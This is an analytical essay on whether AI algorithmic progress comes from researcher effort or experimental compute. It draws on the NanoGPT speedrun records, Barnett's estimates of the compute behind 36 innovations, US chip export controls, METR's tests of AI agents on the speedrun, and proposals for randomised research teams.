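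Another GPT-2 figure is also 2.5-fold a year, but it includes the effect of cheaper hardware. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the largest GPT-2 in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy saying he could beat that model's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, a 600-fold fall in cost.

Karpathy's log for this project, nanochat's *Leaderboard*, makes a rough breakdown possible. His run used 4.3 × 10^19 operations. He believes OpenAI trained the original on 100 billion tokens, and with 1.6 billion parameters the 6 · N · D rule gives 9.6 × 10^20 operations, about 22 times as many. Gundlach's post on the speedrun, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimates that operations became roughly ten times cheaper between 2019 and 2024:

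| Part of the 600-fold fall in cost | Rough factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper operations | 10× |
| Fewer operations | 22× |
| Chips running closer to full speed, plus any error in the other two | 2.7× |

A 22-fold saving over seven years is just under 1.6-fold a year. OpenAI may have used anywhere from a third to three times as many tokens as Karpathy believes, so the rate could be between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Some of the saving also comes from better training text.

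More efficient use of chips contributes a factor of about 20 in Whitfill's analysis but less than 3 in this table. This is probably because Whitfill compares old and new software on today's chips, which the old software would use inefficiently, whereas the table starts from the chips OpenAI used at the time. As with Rebel and Stockfish, part of the gain comes from combining new software with a new machine.

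Once hardware and running speed are set aside, the GPT-2 speedrun record fits with slow progress at small scale. Gundlach puts the remaining gain at 1.61-fold a year, which he calls suspiciously close to the 1.58-fold from his team's retraining experiments, but the match is partly luck. The 1.58 figure is a 155-fold gain averaged over 2012 to 2023. Averaged over 2017 to 2025, the period Forethought gives, the same gain would be 1.9-fold a year. It also includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which the speedrun's gain does not, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks don't work on larger models, that entrants tuned too closely to one target, and that his experiments missed some improvements.

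### Borrowed ideas and cheap experiments

The speedrun started in 2024 with a design from 2019, so entrants could begin by adding what the rest of the field had found in those five years. METR used an AI model to help sort the records by where the main idea came from. Imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ones 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6-fold. Measured in doublings, the invented ideas account for only about 14% of the progress.

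The main factor the contest doesn't control for is the use of methods developed elsewhere. Entrants make their final runs on eight chips, but the people who developed the methods they import may have had thousands. One record improved by 30% largely because the entrant switched to a newly released software library. Gains from imported ideas could therefore come from either research effort or compute.

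The later records are more useful because entrants had done most of the catching up by January 2025, when the record stood at about three minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near there until July and then fell by a fifth. The eight chips were the same throughout, so they don't explain why the record stalled or why it later fell.

A second study of the records, METR (2026), examined how much human work they took. It found that training time fell by 57% (a 2.3-fold gain) from January 2025 to April 2026, mostly through original changes. Progress at this small target did not level off, as it should have if efficiency rose only because larger training runs made known methods worthwhile.

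Experimental compute does not seem to have been scarce either. METR interviewed two entrants who had set 25 of the records between them. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total, and they said entrants commonly tested ideas on a single H100 or an online service. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They recalled spending an average of 24 hours on each of six records. If the other records took as long, their labour was worth about $90,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, and compute made up roughly 7% of the total cost. The spending method would then give labour a weight of about 0.93, well above the estimates of one-third and two-thirds for AI companies.

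This is good evidence that research effort can drive progress when experiments are cheap. But experiments are unusually cheap here, and they get cheaper as the recipe gets faster. At $3 per chip-hour, a full trial of the 45-minute recipe cost $18, while a trial of the 1.43-minute recipe costs under 60 cents. AI companies keep moving to larger models, so their full-size tests tend to get more expensive.

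New ideas did not seem to get harder to find, perhaps also because trials needed less compute. METR estimates that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work throughout this period, which implies a φ close to 1. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of effort are rough. It used a language model to estimate the hours from the code and discussion behind each record, then multiplied the results by 1.58 to match what the two entrants remembered.

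The contest also shows how much the estimated returns to research (r) depend on when one starts counting effort. METR's figures imply about 330 hours of cumulative effort by January 2025 and 1,650 by April 2026. Effort doubled 2.3 times while speed doubled 1.2 times, which gives an r of about 0.5. Adding 10,000 hours to both totals for the outside research that entrants drew on would raise r to about 7.

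It is uncertain whether the gains carry over to large models. Muon, the optimiser that may save a factor of 2, started in the speedrun, and the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 adopted it. Gundlach found similar gains on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger on the small model. The contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale.

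Karpathy's project contains an example of each kind. His batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, came from tests on a 12-layer model. He had to run experiments on a 26-layer model to learn that it preferred twice as much. But AI agents later found a set of improvements on a 12-layer model that worked equally well on a 24-layer one and cut its training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. (The largest single step in his log, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came with a new dataset.)

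### What it cost to find 36 innovations

Barnett estimated the compute used for discovery directly. He listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they build on. For each one, he went back to the original paper, added up the operations used to train every model in it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. On his speed scale, an H100 manages about 1,000 trillion operations per second:

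| Innovation | Operations used in the paper | Hardware speed, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

All the experiments in the Transformer paper together used slightly less compute than Karpathy's single $73 run.

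Barnett considers two caps, one on total operations, set at GPT-2's training compute, and one on hardware, set at eight H100s. Each would have blocked about half of these innovations, but not always the same ones. ZeRO needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so the hardware cap would have blocked it. The cap on operations would not have, because its inventors could test it with a few steps of training. A quarter of the innovations, including ZeRO, used negligible operations.

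The caps look less damaging if each innovation is weighted by the compute it saved, because the switch to Transformers provides most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, and the experiments in the Transformer paper fit easily under both caps. But most of the Transformer's saving appears only in training runs that the caps would have forbidden.

These results favour research effort over experimental compute, but the evidence has some large gaps. The papers leave out failed experiments, and the speedrun entrants told METR that failed ideas took up most of their time. The papers also leave out later tests at larger scale and the earlier research that each innovation builds on. If a compute cap had blocked one early method, it would also have blocked everything that depends on that method. But researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller tests, so Barnett's totals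 are a lower bound on the compute people used, not on the compute they needed.

The trend gives less support to research effort as the source of progress. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations rose 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold, while computing speed per dollar rose only 1.3-fold. If operations keep growing at that rate, a compute cap set at ten times today's typical requirement would block half of new innovations within two and a half years. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation would use about 1,000 H100s. But people may use more compute simply because they have it, so the trend doesn't show that good ideas need more.

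### Serial programs, graphics chips and export controls

When Hanson made his argument in 2013, progress had recently slowed in serial hardware, which performs one step after another, but not in parallel hardware, which performs many steps at once. He predicted that if hardware drives algorithmic progress, serial algorithms should also start improving more slowly, while parallel ones should keep their pace. Suppose both kinds of algorithm had improved by 40% a year, and serial ones then fell to 20% while parallel ones stayed at 40%. Anything that affected both equally, such as better programming tools, could not explain the difference, so hardware would be the likely cause.

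If researchers left serial problems for parallel ones because of the new chips, research effort fell along with hardware growth, and the effects of the two would be hard to separate. The prediction also follows from only one version of the compute explanation. A serial program runs on one processor, but its developers can test a thousand variants on a thousand processors, much as the Stockfish team does with its volunteers' computers. Experimental compute for serial algorithms could therefore keep growing after serial hardware slowed. A slowdown would support the idea that progress depends on machines fast enough to run new algorithms, but steady progress would not count against the idea that experiments drive discovery.

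The arrival of general-purpose graphics chips was a larger shock. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats an observation by the AI researcher Rich Sutton that breakthroughs have more often come from simple methods that can use growing compute than from knowledge designed by hand, especially since 2010. The timing fits the compute explanation, but the observation doesn't compare efficiency before and after the chips arrived. The AlexNet curve can't either, because it starts in 2012 with a network already trained on graphics chips.

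Other things changed in the same years. AlexNet depended on ImageNet's labelled photographs as well as fast chips, and its success drew people and money into the field. Measuring progress on learning methods that graphics chips hardly speed up would help separate these explanations. If those methods also improved faster after 2012, growing interest is the better explanation. If only methods suited to graphics chips did, hardware explains more of the change, though researchers may also have switched to those methods because they suited the hardware.

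US export controls on AI chips are closer to the ideal experiment, because they restrict compute in China without directly removing researchers. Barnett infers that they are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress there, because Chinese companies probably already have enough hardware for most innovations. But he bases this inference on his analysis of compute caps, not on what happened after the controls. Five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own, but companies tend to cite their own work, so this doesn't prove that a restricted company can still innovate.

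A Chinese laboratory can also keep up by adopting published methods, using chips it bought earlier, or training on the answers of other companies' models. Chinese investors became much more interested in language models over the same period, which would have added researchers as the controls reduced access to chips. An informative test would compare how much compute each laboratory's original ideas saved before and after it lost access to chips, using similar laboratories elsewhere as a baseline. If the savings held steady with a constant staff, research effort would be the better explanation, while a sharp fall would favour compute.

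Restrictions on compute may also change which kinds of algorithms researchers look for. Barnett expects scarcity to push them towards ideas that need less compute. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a contest that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens but doesn't limit compute, has the opposite effect. Its organisers say that the range of promising algorithms changes dramatically, and that very large models and compute-heavy optimisers become worthwhile. A laboratory under export controls could therefore remain just as inventive and still fall behind on a curve that tracks the largest runs.

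### Agents on the same chips

With AI agents, an evaluator can start the same research project many times from the same point, which would be hard to arrange with people. METR did this with six AI models, each starting from the speedrun record of March 2026. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days on running itself and its experiments. When METR retested the results, it found no improvement from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.5 had cut training time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

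Since every agent had access to the same chips, the difference reflects the quality of the research rather than the supply of compute. But these were single runs, and each agent decided how much to spend on experiments. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, compared with roughly 7% for the two human entrants. The agents may have run more trials to make up for weaker judgement. METR's explanation is that its set-up encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to so many chips.

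METR tried earlier versions with 8 chips instead of 32. With more chips and better tools for parallel experiments, agents used up their thinking budget about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious ideas. This comparison is the closest METR came to changing compute alone, but the tools changed too, and METR calls the observation anecdotal.

The AI company Prime Intellect used much more compute in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Two agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and lets entrants change little besides the optimiser and its settings. They did about 10,000 runs over 14,000 chip-hours and reduced the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Abundant compute did not bring a large gain, but the agents' effort rose along with the number of experiments, so the result doesn't show whether effort or compute limited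 their progress.

Separating research effort from compute would take at least four groups of agents, one for each combination of a small or large thinking budget and a small or large experiment budget. If extra thinking helped even with a small experiment budget, that would favour research effort as the source of progress. If it helped only with a large one, the two inputs would be complements.

Such results might not apply to human researchers. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs", research that needs many trials and little insight. The results could also become outdated quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR's test left out newer models such as Opus 5, whose developer claims it wastes less effort on dead ends.

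### Randomised teams and a question for managers

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. The two would then vary independently, and a team's funding would no longer reflect its prospects. They accept that this experiment would be expensive and suggest using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

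The idea production function predicts different answers under each explanation. This table shows how much faster algorithms would improve at first if λ is 1:

| Assumption | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only research effort matters | 2× | 1× | 2× |
| Only experimental compute matters | 1× | 2× | 2× |
| Two-thirds weight on labour, σ = 1 | 1.59× | 1.26× | 2× |
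| Equal weights, σ = 2.58 | 1.47× | 1.47× | 2× |
| Equal weights, σ = 1 | 1.41× | 1.41× | 2× |
| Perfect complements, σ = 0 | 1× | 1× | 2× |

The two-thirds weight is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. Their 2025 essay, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, argues for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the possibility that a shortage of experimental compute could hold back automated research.

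Asking about both inputs together reveals λ. If managers expect doubling both inputs to make progress only 1.4 times as fast, λ is 0.5, and the other answers need to be adjusted to match. Asking about one input at a time shows how much each matters at the margin.

But doubling is too small a change to measure σ well. With equal weights, a σ of 2.58 predicts a factor of 1.47 and a σ of 1 predicts 1.41, a difference no manager could detect. With ten times the researchers, the predictions would be 4.6 and 3.2. A tenfold increase is also closer to what would happen if AI systems took over the research, but managers have no experience of such a change. A survey would measure only beliefs, and managers who wrongly think compute is the key to progress would make the same mistake in a survey as in their budgets.

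Randomised teams would avoid this problem but create others. Teams in the same company share what they learn, so a team with few chips might use a method that a team with many chips discovered. The experiment would then understate the value of compute, as the speedrun does. Keeping the teams apart would fix this but slow the company's research. Good ideas also arrive irregularly, so the company would need many teams to tell a real difference from one lucky discovery.

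The company would also have to test each team's algorithm in training runs of several sizes. If teams with more experimental compute found improvements that cut the compute needed by the same factor at every size, the experiments would be the source of the gains. If their improvements helped only in large runs, a company whose training compute stopped growing would get much less from them. Assigning some teams to improve a small model and others a large one, with the same number of chips, would help show whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. The two estimates of σ disagree on this point.
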